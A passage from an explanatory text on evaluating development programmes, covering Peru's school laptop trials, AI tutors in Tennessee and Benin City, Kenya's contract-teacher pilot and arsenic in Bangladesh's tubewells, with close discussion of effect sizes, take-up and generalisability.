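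The method needs no comparison group, which makes it attractive to an organisation that has switched everyone to a new system on the same day. It does need several measurements from before the launch. The Millennium Villages had a single baseline survey, but a clinic or a helpline may have years of weekly records. The method's weakness is that it assumes the old trend would have continued, and child mortality in Africa did not follow its old trend. An evaluator who extended the slow decline of the early 2000s would have credited the villages with a faster decline that was happening across whole countries, which is close to what the *Lancet* paper did. Evaluators of AI projects could make the same mistake, because people are taking up general-purpose chatbots on their own, much as Kenyans were buying mobile phones. Difference-in-differences can guard against this if a comparison site is available.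 With many such sites, an evaluator can use synthetic control, which combines them into a weighted average that tracks the deployment site's past.

Wilder and Zhou ask researchers who have only before-and-after data to report at least how the outcome was moving before the launch and whether the people in the data changed. If the helpline attracts women who live near town, the share who reach a clinic will rise even if its advice is useless. They would also limit what authors can claim from small pilots, which can show that a system is workable and reveal practical problems but usually can't measure its impact. For full trials, they recommend registering the outcomes and the analysis in advance. Many journals that publish field experiments already require this, but AI conferences do not. They also want authors to justify their choice of outcome when they use one that a digital platform happens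 to record. Health-messaging projects, for example, sometimes measure how much people engage with the messages because that is easier than finding out whether they became healthier.

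## Laptops in Peruvian schools that did not raise learning

Evaluators disagreed about what would have happened without the Millennium Villages Project. There is less room for such disagreement about Peru's school laptops, because a lottery among hundreds of poor rural schools decided which would receive them first. Researchers used official records to track the pupils for ten years.

### What One Laptop per Child promised

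A team from the MIT Media Lab announced One Laptop per Child (OLPC) in 2005. They designed a cheap, sturdy laptop, the XO, for children aged 6 to 12, and hoped to sell it to governments for $100. *MIT Professor Touts $100 Laptops at Educational Technology Conference* (Borja, 2006) reported that the project aimed to provide up to 150 million laptops by 2008. By early 2012 it had distributed just over two million, at about $200 each. Peru had the most, with 902,000, which at that price would have cost about $180 million. Each laptop cost nearly half of what Peru spent per primary pupil in a year.

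OLPC's *Mission* page argued that building schools and training teachers was perhaps the slowest way to help children with little schooling, and that a faster way was to engage the children themselves. The idea came from constructionism, Seymour Papert's theory that children learn best by making things. The page also explained why a school computer lab would not do. If 40 children share 10 computers for 50 minutes a week, each child gets 12.5 minutes. OLPC's argument amounts to this theory of change:

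1. Every child and teacher in a school gets a laptop.
2. Children own their laptops and take them home, so they use them for far longer than they would in a lab.
3. The laptops connect to one another and to the internet.
4. Children write, program and explore together, while teachers guide them.
5. Children become better thinkers and learn more in every subject, including reading and maths.
6. Better-educated children help to lift their communities out of poverty.

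OLPC's evidence for the later steps was mostly examples and surveys from richer countries. In one American study of laptop schools, 76% of students said they enjoyed writing on a laptop more than on paper. That does not show that they learned more, or that a child in a Peruvian village would.

### The first trial, after 15 months

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reported the first large randomised trial of the programme. The trial covered 319 small rural schools, and the lottery assigned 209 of them to receive laptops. After about 15 months, those schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the control schools. In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school and 42% had used one at home, compared with 26% and 4% in the control schools.

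Maths and language scores were practically identical in schools with and without the laptops. The estimated effect on the average of the two scores was 0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.11.

Cristia and colleagues also looked for changes that might lead to learning, but attendance, time spent on homework and motivation did not improve. Reading habits did not change either, although each laptop held about 200 books and only a quarter of children in the control schools had more than five at home. According to the laptops' log files, about half the children had started four or more sessions in the previous week, and a session lasted about 40 minutes. The word processor, browser and other standard programs made up 45% of the applications children opened, games 18%, music 14% and programming 5%. Hardly any of the software covered the maths or language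 curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on what to use for which lesson.

Children in the laptop schools did score higher on tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, or about five months of normal development. The result was borderline, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100.

### The ten-year follow-up

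After that trial ended in 2011, the government gave laptops to the control schools, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024) used other schools for their long-term follow-up, *Laptops in the Long-Run*. They took 531 schools from the same lottery, 296 with laptops and 235 without, and tracked pupils through national exams and enrolment records until 2019. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors they report.

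| Result | Control schools | Effect of the laptops | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, second grade | – | −0.04 SD | −0.14 to 0.05 |
| Reading, second grade | – | −0.06 SD | −0.15 to 0.04 |
| Maths, eighth grade | – | +0.03 SD | −0.06 to 0.11 |
| Reading, eighth grade | – | −0.01 SD | −0.11 to 0.09 |
| Moved up a grade each year | 86.9% | −1.0 points | −2.0 to 0.0 |
| Finished primary school on time | 69.6% | −2.2 points | −4.4 to 0.0 |
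| Finished primary school at all | 95.7% | −0.2 points | −1.2 to 0.8 |
| Finished secondary school on time | 66.4% | −3.1 points | −6.2 to 0.0 |
| Entered university on time | 6.0% | −1.1 points | −2.7 to 0.5 |

A null result is informative only if it excludes benefits large enough to matter. For second-grade maths, the upper end of the interval is −0.044 + 1.96 × 0.049 ≈ 0.05 SD, which would move a child from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. But second-graders had spent at most two years in a school with laptops. For eighth-graders, who had had laptops for much of primary school, the data do not exclude a gain of up to 0.11 SD. The researchers also tested fifth- and sixth-graders in 2013, after four years of the programme, but in too few schools to exclude a gain of 0.2 SD.

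The negative estimates for progress through school should be treated cautiously, because when researchers test many outcomes, a few will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the effects on finishing school on time were no longer significant. The revised paper, *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), therefore reports no significant effects on completing primary or secondary school, though it still finds some evidence that fewer pupils moved up a grade each year.

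In 2011 the government began sending laptops to the control schools too, and by 2013 they had one for every four pupils. From then on the study compared schools with a laptop for each child to schools where pupils shared a few. If laptops help children learn, this makes the estimated benefit too small. Between 2009 and 2016 the treatment schools had on average about 0.87 more XO laptops per pupil than the control schools. If benefits rise in proportion to the number of laptops, the upper limit on the effect for second-grade maths becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.06 SD, which hardly alters the conclusion.

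That adjustment would be too small if a few shared laptops provided most of the benefit. The early years are a better check because the gap in access was larger. In 2010 the control schools had only about three XOs per 100 pupils, yet the estimated effects on that year's exam scores were around −0.1 SD in both subjects, though imprecise. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its findings hold in the earlier years.

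### Where the chain broke

In 2013 the researchers surveyed teachers and pupils in 70 of the laptop schools and 70 of the control schools. Their results make it possible to follow the programme along its theory of change:

| Step | Control schools | Difference in laptop schools |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with their own XO at school | 29% | +45 points |
| Pupils who took an XO home | 2% | +19 points |
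| Teachers with training in using the XO | 28% | +35 points |
| Teachers' skill with the XO | – | +0.16 SD (not significant) |
| Hours a week of computer use in class | 3.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Hours a week in maths lessons | 0.7 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Pupils' skill with the XO | – | +0.40 SD |
| Pupils' skill with an ordinary PC | – | +0.17 SD (borderline) |
| Pupils' cognitive skills | – | +0.14 SD (not significant) |

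The laptops arrived, and many teachers attended the training, which was supposed to last 40 hours. But the training did not measurably improve their computer skills, and lessons changed little. Classes in the control schools already used computers for almost four hours a week, with far fewer machines, so giving every child a laptop added less than an hour a week. Children learned to operate the XO laptop, but this skill carried over only weakly to ordinary computers and not detectably to the internet.

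Cueto and colleagues conclude that cognitive skills did not improve, which is a little too strong. The estimate of 0.14 SD is slightly larger than the 0.11 SD in the first trial, though it comes from fewer schools and its interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.32. Reasoning may have improved modestly, but any gain did not show up in exam results.

### More time or better teaching

After the first trial, the programme's defenders argued that the researchers had measured too early. OLPC News' *An Alternative Reading of the IADB Study on Peru's OLPC Implementation* described teachers' adoption of technology as long and difficult. Eugenio Severín, one of the evaluators, also called such programmes a work in progress and recommended continuing and improving them, according to Stabroek News (2012).

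If schools were slowly learning to use the laptops, each new class of second-graders should have gained more than the last. The estimated effects on maths from 2009 to 2016 were −0.05, −0.10, 0.02, 0.04, −0.08, −0.20, 0.08 and −0.09 SD. These show no upward trend, although each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2 SD, so there could be a small one. Lakdawala and colleagues, whom Cueto and colleagues cite, estimated that internet access in Peruvian primary schools raised scores by 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. That study did not use a lottery, but it suggests that a delayed benefit from the laptops would have shown up in Peru's exams.

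Peru also departed from OLPC's plan. Almost none of the schools in the first trial had internet access, and only about 40% of pupils regularly took their laptops home. Some head teachers wanted to protect the machines, and some parents feared having to pay for damage. To estimate the effect if every child had taken a laptop home, Cristia and colleagues made the extreme assumption that all the benefit comes from home use. They divided the estimated effect by 0.4 and got 0.01 SD. They considered a large benefit unlikely, but the margin of error is also divided by 0.4, so the calculation can't rule out an effect of nearly 0.3 SD. The trial provides no estimate of what internet access would have added.

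The case for better teaching support is stronger. In OLPC News' *Claudia Urrea's Reaction to IDB's OLPC Peru Evaluation*, a reply to the first trial, Urrea accepted that the initial training had not been enough but stressed how hard conditions in Peru were. Oscar Becerra, who had run the programme, thought computer training was never the main problem. In Sugar Labs' *Oscar Becerra on OLPC Peru Long-Term Impact*, he cites a 2007 assessment of 180,000 Peruvian teachers, in which 62% fell short of the reading level needed for primary school and 92% did not reach sixth-grade level in maths.

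These figures help explain why the laptops changed so little in class. But they also undermine OLPC's original argument that children could make progress without waiting for better teachers. A programme that works only with strong teaching support has a different theory of change and costs more, and neither Peruvian trial tested one.

Other research suggests that support can matter a great deal when the software teaches the curriculum. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal tested the effect of helping schools organise their use of Khan Academy, an online platform of lessons and exercises, in 83 government boarding schools in India that all had access to it. In *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?*, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2025) recommend software that adapts to each child's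 level, which schools could use in a computer lab without buying personal laptops, although OLPC had dismissed labs as inadequate.

### An AI tutor in Tennessee

An AI tutor could in principle supply what the XO lacked, because a child who is stuck can ask it for an explanation. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* nevertheless cites the laptops as a warning. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Khanmigo is a chatbot within Khan Academy that offers hints and questions instead of answers.

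In each school, the researchers chose one or two of the three grades at random. Pupils in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their existing daily remedial sessions. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software. Pupils left the sessions once they caught up, and 40% of those in the study had done so by the last term. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of the children the programme had helped most.

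The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD per school year, which is significant only at the 10% level. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more. These are intention-to-treat effects. Pupils in the chosen grades spent an average of 61% of their terms in the sessions during the second year, so the implied effect of a full year's participation is 0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, calls this "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The figure is too high if pupils who left the sessions kept some of the benefit. A district deciding whether to pay for the programme should use the smaller figures. Even on those, the programme may be good value at about $15 per pupil a year. The main test also determined which exercises Khan Academy gave each pupil,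 so results from the separate state exam, which Oreopoulos and Low have yet to add, will be a useful check.

The AI tutor, Khanmigo, may have contributed nothing to the gain. An hour of practice with it on Khan Academy raised scores by about 0.007 SD, while earlier research on Khan Academy without the tutor had found 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. The trial could not separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of Khan Academy because every pupil in the programme received both. According to *AI-Powered Tutoring* in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers chose this design to give themselves the best chance of detecting an effect of the whole package. A third group using Khan Academy alone would have shown what Khanmigo added, but would have left fewer pupils in each group.

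### Why pupils seldom asked for help

Detailed records for 563 pupils in the second year show how little they used the tutor. Although 96% sent it at least one message, the typical pupil sent none on two-thirds of the days they practised. The pupils made mistakes in 56,362 exercise sessions and messaged the tutor in 9,362 of these, or one in six.

The pupils sent 94,485 messages. Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions made up 39% and clicks on suggested prompts 24%. Another 13% were low-effort messages such as "idk" or demands for the answer, and 9% had nothing to do with maths, such as requests for jokes. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. That is about 13,700 messages, or 24 per pupil over the school year.

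The tutor was free and pupils had supervised time to use it, so the usual barriers were absent. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that asking for help takes effort now for an uncertain benefit later, and that struggling pupils are the least likely to ask. They did not test these explanations. Having to open the chat window seems to have mattered little. Khan Academy made it open automatically from January 2026, and there was no detectable increase in the number of messages pupils sent. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for "a keen, engaged student" but that most students did not use it that way.

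Pupils have also made little use of other AI tutors. LA School Report describes a programme whose pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Take-up was high, however, in a trial in Sierra Leone where teachers led the sessions.

### What counts of users and messages can show

Low take-up can make a useful product look ineffective. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.20 SD among pupils who use it regularly, but only 15% do. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 SD. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a trial would need (1 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 44 times as many pupils to detect this effect as it would if everyone used the tutor regularly. As with the social funds in Malawi and Zambia, an evaluator would need participation figures to explain a null result.

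Low take-up explains less of the result in Peru, where most children used the laptops at school. They used them largely for things the exams did not test.

Usage counts are most informative when they compare use with need. Khan Academy could report that 96% of pupils had used its tutor and had sent it nearly 95,000 messages, just as Peru could report a laptop for every child, but these figures measure outputs. The share of mistakes after which a pupil asked for help is more informative, because it puts an upper limit on how much tutoring took place.

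Even a good count cannot show that the tutoring worked. A pupil who gives only an answer may be barely trying or may be doing exactly what Khanmigo asked, and the records do not distinguish the two. Selection bias is also a problem. In the Tennessee trial, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo gained slightly more in maths, but the association disappeared once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for how many skills each pupil had mastered in the exercises.

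## Contract teachers in Kenya, from pilot to government programme

The Peruvian trials tested a programme that the government was already running. More often, a charity or research team first tries something on a small scale, it works, and a government decides to copy it. In Kenya, researchers tested one such intervention again while the government was taking it over.

### A promising intervention

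A contract teacher works for a fixed term, for less pay than a civil servant and without the job security. Kenya had good reasons to want them. It abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003, and in early 2011 its education ministry reported a shortage of 61,000 teachers. Civil-service teachers earned an average of $261 a month, while the local teachers whom parents hired to fill gaps earned $56.

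Contract teachers might raise learning because extra staff make classes smaller. Schools can also keep the good teachers and let the others go, and teachers who could lose their jobs have a reason to turn up and work harder. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) cites gains in two earlier trials. In western Kenya, where a charity ran the programme, 19 months with a contract teacher raised pupils' scores by 0.3 SD. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where schools could use the extra teacher as they liked, the average gain across all pupils was about 0.15 SD.

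### One contract, two operators

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for contract teachers, and Bold and colleagues designed a pilot to help it decide the details. They selected 192 crowded government primary schools across all eight provinces and sorted them into groups of three similar schools. Within each group, a lottery assigned one school to get a contract teacher through the education ministry, one to get a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya (the local branch of an international charity), and one to get none, so each arm had 64 schools.

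The teachers started in June 2010 on the same terms in both arms, and pupils took maths and English tests in October 2011. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Adjustment for earlier scores | World Vision schools | Government schools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 (−0.06 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.33) | 0.03 (−0.20 to 0.26) |
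| School's average score in 2009 | 0.18 (0.01 to 0.36) | 0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.35) |
| Change within each school since 2009 | 0.18 (0.00 to 0.35) | −0.02 (−0.21 to 0.16) | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) |

Bold and colleagues prefer the estimates adjusted for baseline scores, in which World Vision's teachers raised scores and the government's did not. Before the programme began, pupils in the government arm scored 0.14 SD above the control schools, compared with 0.04 SD for the World Vision arm. The researchers checked the lottery and the test data, found no sign of a fault and treated the imbalance as chance. Adjusting for such an imbalance is standard practice, but without the adjustment there is almost no gap between the two operators.

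The World Vision result is easier to accept because it agrees with the earlier trials. After rough corrections for how long and how directly pupils were exposed, the gain per pupil per year was about 0.25 SD, between the 0.19 SD from western Kenya and the 0.30 SD from India. One aim of the study was to find out whether western Kenya was special, according to *Scaling-up Education Reforms in Kenya* from the International Growth Centre (IGC), which helped to fund the research. Western Kenya apparently was not special, since a charity could get similar results across the country.

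### Why the government's teachers achieved less

The contract, the recruitment rules and the required teaching certificate were the same in both arms. Class sizes also can't explain the gap, because they hardly fell in either arm. Many schools seem to have moved an existing teacher to another grade when the new one arrived. The researchers therefore looked at who got the jobs, how well each operator ran the programme, and how teachers understood their contracts.

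| | Government | World Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers with post-secondary education | 20% | 2% |
| Teachers who were friends or relatives of school staff or committee members | 67% | 37% |
| Teachers present when researchers visited | 63% | 73% |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 85% | 96% |
| Average delay in paying salaries | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| Teachers who felt that the teachers' union represented them | 38% | 15% |

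Late pay may explain a third of the gap, since each month of delay was associated with a test-score gain about 0.06 SD smaller. Favouritism in hiring is a less likely explanation, because schools that hired friends and relatives did no worse than others.

Bold and colleagues put the most stress on a political explanation. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and eventually called a national strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The deal did not cover the teachers in the pilot, but those working for the government could reasonably expect similar treatment, which would have given them less reason to fear a poor review.

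Scores rose by 0.21 SD less where the contract teacher felt represented by the union. The share of teachers who felt this way was only 23 percentage points higher in the government arm, so this difference can account for 0.23 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05 SD, or less than a third of the gap between the two arms. Bold and colleagues point out that 0.21 SD roughly equals the whole gap, but that comparison makes the explanation look stronger than it is.

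A further test adds support for the political explanation. In the government arm, the programme's effect was 0.29 SD smaller where teachers had contact with the union, and 0.26 SD smaller where one of the 18,000 teachers worked at the same school. World Vision schools did not show this pattern. On these figures, the backlash explains about half the gap. However, both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and contact with the union was not randomly assigned.

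### The version that the government chose

The pilot also varied the contract. Some teachers earned $67 a month and others $121. In half the schools, the school committee, which includes parents, hired and paid the teacher, and in the other half officials did so centrally. Half the committees received training in overseeing the teacher.

Higher pay combined with trained committees worked best, raising scores by 0.36 SD more than the average of the other versions. This combination raised scores by 0.53 SD even when the government ran it and hired centrally, though this was tested in only four schools. The national programme left out the training. The closest version in the pilot, also tested in four government schools, had an estimated effect of −0.25 SD, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.31. Groups this small are weak evidence on their own. Bold and colleagues had no data on how much the 18,000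 teachers' pupils learned, so the trial does not measure the effect of the programme that Kenya adopted.

### What has to stay the same

The IGC defines external validity as the degree to which a study's results can be generalised to other contexts. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman distinguish four things that can differ between a study and the place where someone wants to use its result: the people, the treatment, the outcome measured and the context.

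Differences between people are the easiest to handle, provided that the trial shows who benefits. Suppose the pregnancy helpline raises timely care by 5 percentage points among women who live near a clinic and by 1 point among the rest. If 42.5% of women in the trial region live near a clinic, the average effect is 0.425 × 5 + 0.575 × 1 = 2.7 points. In a remote region where only 10% do, the prediction is 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.4 points. In general,

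predicted effect = Σ (share of group g in the new place × effect on group g in the trial)

The formula works only if the effect on each group stays the same. A woman near a clinic must gain 5 points in the new region too, and she will not if the clinic there has no midwife. This calculation would have failed in Kenya, because the two arms had similar pupils, schools and contract wording but differed in whether teachers believed the contract.

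### How much results vary

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) measured how well one study predicts another of the same type of programme. Its data cover 635 papers and 20 types of programme, from school meals to microcredit, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter on trial design. A study correctly predicted whether a similar study would find a positive or a negative effect 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error in predicting the size of the effect was about 249%, so if a programme raises test scores by 0.10 SD on average, a forecast for the next site would typically be off by about 0.25 SD.

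The results of some programmes generalise much better than those of others. In 2019 slides with the same title, Vivalt lists three cases in which the predicted direction was right at least 90% of the time. These were the effects of bednets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For microcredit and financial training, the predictions were barely better than chance. Only 9% of the variation came from sampling error, so larger samples would not have removed most of it. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even when Vivalt compared studies of similar size. The Kenyan result fits this pattern, although Bold and colleagues note that conditions in the successful Indian trial were closer to those in their government arm.

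Repeating a sound trial at many sites does not necessarily solve the problem, because the first sites may differ from later ones. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott studied 111 randomised trials of Opower, a programme that gives American households information to encourage them to save energy. The trials covered 8.6 million households. The first ten sites had detailed data on more than half a million households, according to the World Bank, but predictions from them substantially overstated the savings at the next 101. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas had joined first, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also started with the households that used the most energy and had the most to save.

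Early results can also look too good because researchers and journals prefer to publish successes. *Generalisability* describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared trials of "nudges", small changes in how an office presents a choice. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two American units that apply them in government. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference.

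Evaluations of AI can be biased in the same ways. The first schools and clinics to try a new system are likely to have working computers and enthusiastic managers, and some of the evidence comes from a single site or operator, such as a private clinic network in Nairobi.

### The case against relying on trials

*Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2012), which discusses the Kenyan study for policymakers, cites the economist Angus Deaton's doubts about generalising from trials. Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright later developed the criticism in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). They accept that a well-run trial gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect on the people in it, but the estimate alone does not explain why the programme worked. Most programmes depend on other conditions, which Cartwright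 calls support factors, and a trial can succeed without anyone noticing them.

Someone who wants to use the programme elsewhere needs to know which conditions mattered and whether the new place has them. That knowledge has to come from theory, local experience and other kinds of research. Repeating the trial is not enough. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns over many mornings to expect food when the farmer comes, until one morning he wrings its neck.

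They also warn that random assignment balances groups only on average over many repetitions, so any one trial may start with unequal groups. The Kenyan government arm is an example.

Researchers who run trials can answer that trials can also test explanations. In western Kenya, researchers assigned pupils by lot to either the contract teacher or the existing one, so they could separate the effect of smaller classes from that of the contract. Class size explained little or none of the gain, which made the contract the likelier cause. If the contract works through job incentives, it should fail wherever teachers do not believe they can lose their jobs. Replication also helps when researchers record how sites differ. Vivalt found that accounting for study characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation in results.

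Bold and colleagues add that a trial can directly test whether a programme still works when the government delivers it, as theirs did. They do not think governments are bound to fail, and point to Kenya's successful national deworming campaign, which also grew out of a trial. They think the next step is to test remedies for the obstacles that such studies reveal.

This answers the objection that trials cannot address scale, but a single successful pilot is a weak basis for a national programme. The Kenyan lottery could show that the operator mattered, but the explanation for why still rests on correlations from interviews with 111 teachers. The government had hired its 18,000 teachers a year before the pupils in the pilot took their final tests.

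### An AI tutor in Benin City

The same questions apply to a World Bank pilot of an AI tutor in Nigeria. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025) tested it in after-school English sessions at nine public secondary schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. They chose schools that had computer labs. All first-year senior secondary pupils, who are usually about 15, could apply, and 52% did. A lottery gave 657 applicants a place and left 671 with only their ordinary lessons.

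The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pupils sat in pairs at a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A teacher gave them an opening prompt on a curriculum topic, written to make the chatbot explain instead of supplying answers. The teacher walked round the room to keep pupils on task. Teachers had three days of training and a handbook, and separate monitors recorded attendance, power cuts and internet failures. Pupils attended 72% of sessions on average, so low use was a much smaller problem than in Tennessee.

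| Outcome | Effect in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| English test | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.37) |
| English test, weighted for dropout | 0.19 (0.06 to 0.33) |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.34) |
| School's own English exam, weighted for dropout | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.25) |
| Whole test, including questions on AI and computers | 0.31 (0.18 to 0.44) |
| Whole test, without the largest school | 0.16 (−0.01 to 0.32) |

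These are large effects for a six-week programme. De Simone and colleagues cite a review of education trials in poorer countries in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. The effect on the school's own exam is the most persuasive result, because the exam covered much more than the sessions did. The widely quoted 0.31 is less informative about English, because the test behind it included questions about AI and computers, which the pupils in the programme had just spent six weeks using.

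Dropout is a serious weakness. Only 64% of the pupils with a place and 50% of the others took the final test. If the missing pupils in the control group were unusually strong, the estimated effect is too high. De Simone and colleagues also calculated bounds on the effect, assuming that a place in the programme made nobody less likely to take the test. These bounds put the effect on English between 0.20 and 0.24 SD, before allowing for sampling error. That range is reassuring if the assumption holds.

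The result also depends heavily on one school, Idia College, which supplied a third of the sample. Without it, the effect on the whole test falls by half. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to lost statistical power, but that would only explain a wider confidence interval, not a lower estimate. For a World Bank check, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every table and figure in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* from the original data and code. This rules out errors in running the analysis but does not show whether a second trial would find the same effect.

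The trial also does not isolate the chatbot's effect. Pupils with a place got up to 18 extra hours of English, the use of a computer and a teacher's attention, and the control group got none of these. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the gain, because tutoring by people has little effect in groups this large. They attribute the gain to the whole package and recommend that future trials add a group tutored by teachers without the technology.

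Their forecast for a full school year is much harder to believe. Each session attended was associated with a gain of about 0.031 SD, which they multiply by 72 sessions to get about 2.2 SD, or about 1.6 SD at the pilot's attendance rate. No pupil had attended more than 12 sessions. The data show no sign of diminishing returns within those 12, but they can't show whether returns would diminish over the other 60.

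### What a state-wide programme would change

| | Pilot | State-wide programme |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Nine in one city, all with computer labs | Rural schools too, many of which would need equipment and a connection |
| Pupils | Volunteers | Everyone, if the sessions became part of the school day |
| Supervision | 55 tutors and monitors, including reserves, for 657 pupils | About 8,400 for every 100,000 pupils at the same ratio |
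| Operator | A World Bank project team working with local staff | State officials, with many other duties |
| Chatbot | Free, and the same product throughout | Price and model version both liable to change |

The use of volunteers may matter least, because they had scored slightly higher than non-applicants in the first term and slightly lower in the second. Equipment matters more, because pupils from better-off homes gained more from the sessions, which were among many poorer pupils' first experiences of using a computer.

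The software is the easiest part to copy, while supervision is harder, and the Kenyan results suggest where it might fail. The tutors in Benin City received stipends and transport money, and they might stop staying after school if a state paid them three months late. A political backlash seems less likely, since the programme offers teachers extra pay and does not threaten their jobs. That could change if a state used chatbots to justify hiring fewer teachers.

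De Simone and colleagues acknowledge that effects usually shrink as programmes grow, but hope that better models and smoother delivery will compensate. The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, not counting electricity or school buildings, and they estimate that a full year would cost $124. If the effect on English fell from 0.24 to 0.12 SD under state management, the programme might still be worth the money, but officials would need to know that the effect had halved.

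A state could find out by copying the Kenyan design, with some schools under the pilot team, some under state officials and some waiting their turn. It would need far more schools than the Kenyan study, which had 64 in each arm and a standard error of 0.095 SD on the difference between operators. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 SD, the standard error has to fall to 0.12 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.043. That requires (0.095 ÷ 0.043)² ≈ 5 times as many schools, or a little over 300 in each arm. Tracking individual pupils' scores over time, which the Kenyan team could not do, would reduce that number. A state that cannot equip every school in the same year could also set the order by lottery, as Peru did with its laptops.

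## Arsenic in Bangladesh's tubewells and harms nobody measured

Researchers in Kenya and Benin City tested what pupils had learned because learning was the aim of both programmes. A trial designed this way can miss a harm unrelated to the aim. In Bangladesh, a water programme that met its target also exposed tens of millions of people to arsenic. Smith, Lingas and Rahman (2000), in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh*, call this the largest poisoning of a population in history.

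### Wells that met their target

Ponds and other surface water in Bangladesh carried germs that made infants and children ill and killed many of them. In the 1970s UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, worked with the government to install tubewells as a safer source. A tubewell is a pipe about 5 cm wide, usually sunk less than 200 metres into the ground, with a hand pump on top. Private firms soon installed millions more, and by 2000 three out of four wells were privately owned. *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) puts the total built between the 1970s and the 1990s at 8.6 million. At least 94% of rural Bangladeshis switched from surface water to groundwater.

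UNICEF aimed for 80% of Bangladesh's population to have access to safe drinking water by 2000. By 1997 it reported that the country had passed that figure.

Groundwater in much of Bangladesh contained natural arsenic, which has no taste or smell. Standard water tests did not cover arsenic when the first wells went in, because nobody recognised it as a problem in water supplies. In 1983 K.C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified patients from the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal who had skin damage from arsenic, and the source turned out to be their tubewells. By 1987 several patients had come from Bangladesh. But nobody confirmed contamination in Bangladesh itself until 1993, and a government institute there did not identify its first eight patients until 1994, according to *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years*.

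In 1998 the British Geological Survey collected 2,022 water samples across 41 districts and found that 35% exceeded Bangladesh's limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, five times the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended maximum of 10. The survey team estimated that 21 million people were drinking water above the national limit. *Columbia Program Digs Deeper into Arsenic Dilemma* reports that a fuller survey in 2001 raised that estimate to 35 million, with 57 million above the WHO maximum. Smith and colleagues' often-quoted range of 35 to 77 million is looser, because it counts everyone in regions with some contaminated wells. *Groundwater arsenic and education attainment in Bangladesh* reports that by 2012–13 the numbers had fallen to 20 million above the national limit and 40 million above the WHO maximum.

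The health estimates in 2000 came mostly from Taiwan and Chile, where people had drunk arsenic-contaminated water for longer. They suggested that about 1 in 10 people who drink water with 500 µg/l of arsenic for many years may eventually die of resulting cancers. At 50 µg/l, the risk could be about 1 in 100. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that any specific forecast for Bangladesh was uncertain, but argued that the government should provide clean water immediately rather than wait for better surveys.

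### Why checking the goal did not reveal the harm

UNICEF set its target by counting people with access to a well, which is an output, and assumed that the water was safe. Measuring outcomes would have been better but might still have missed the harm from arsenic. The wells were meant to reduce diarrhoea and child deaths, so an evaluator would naturally have measured those, but arsenic does most of its damage to adults.

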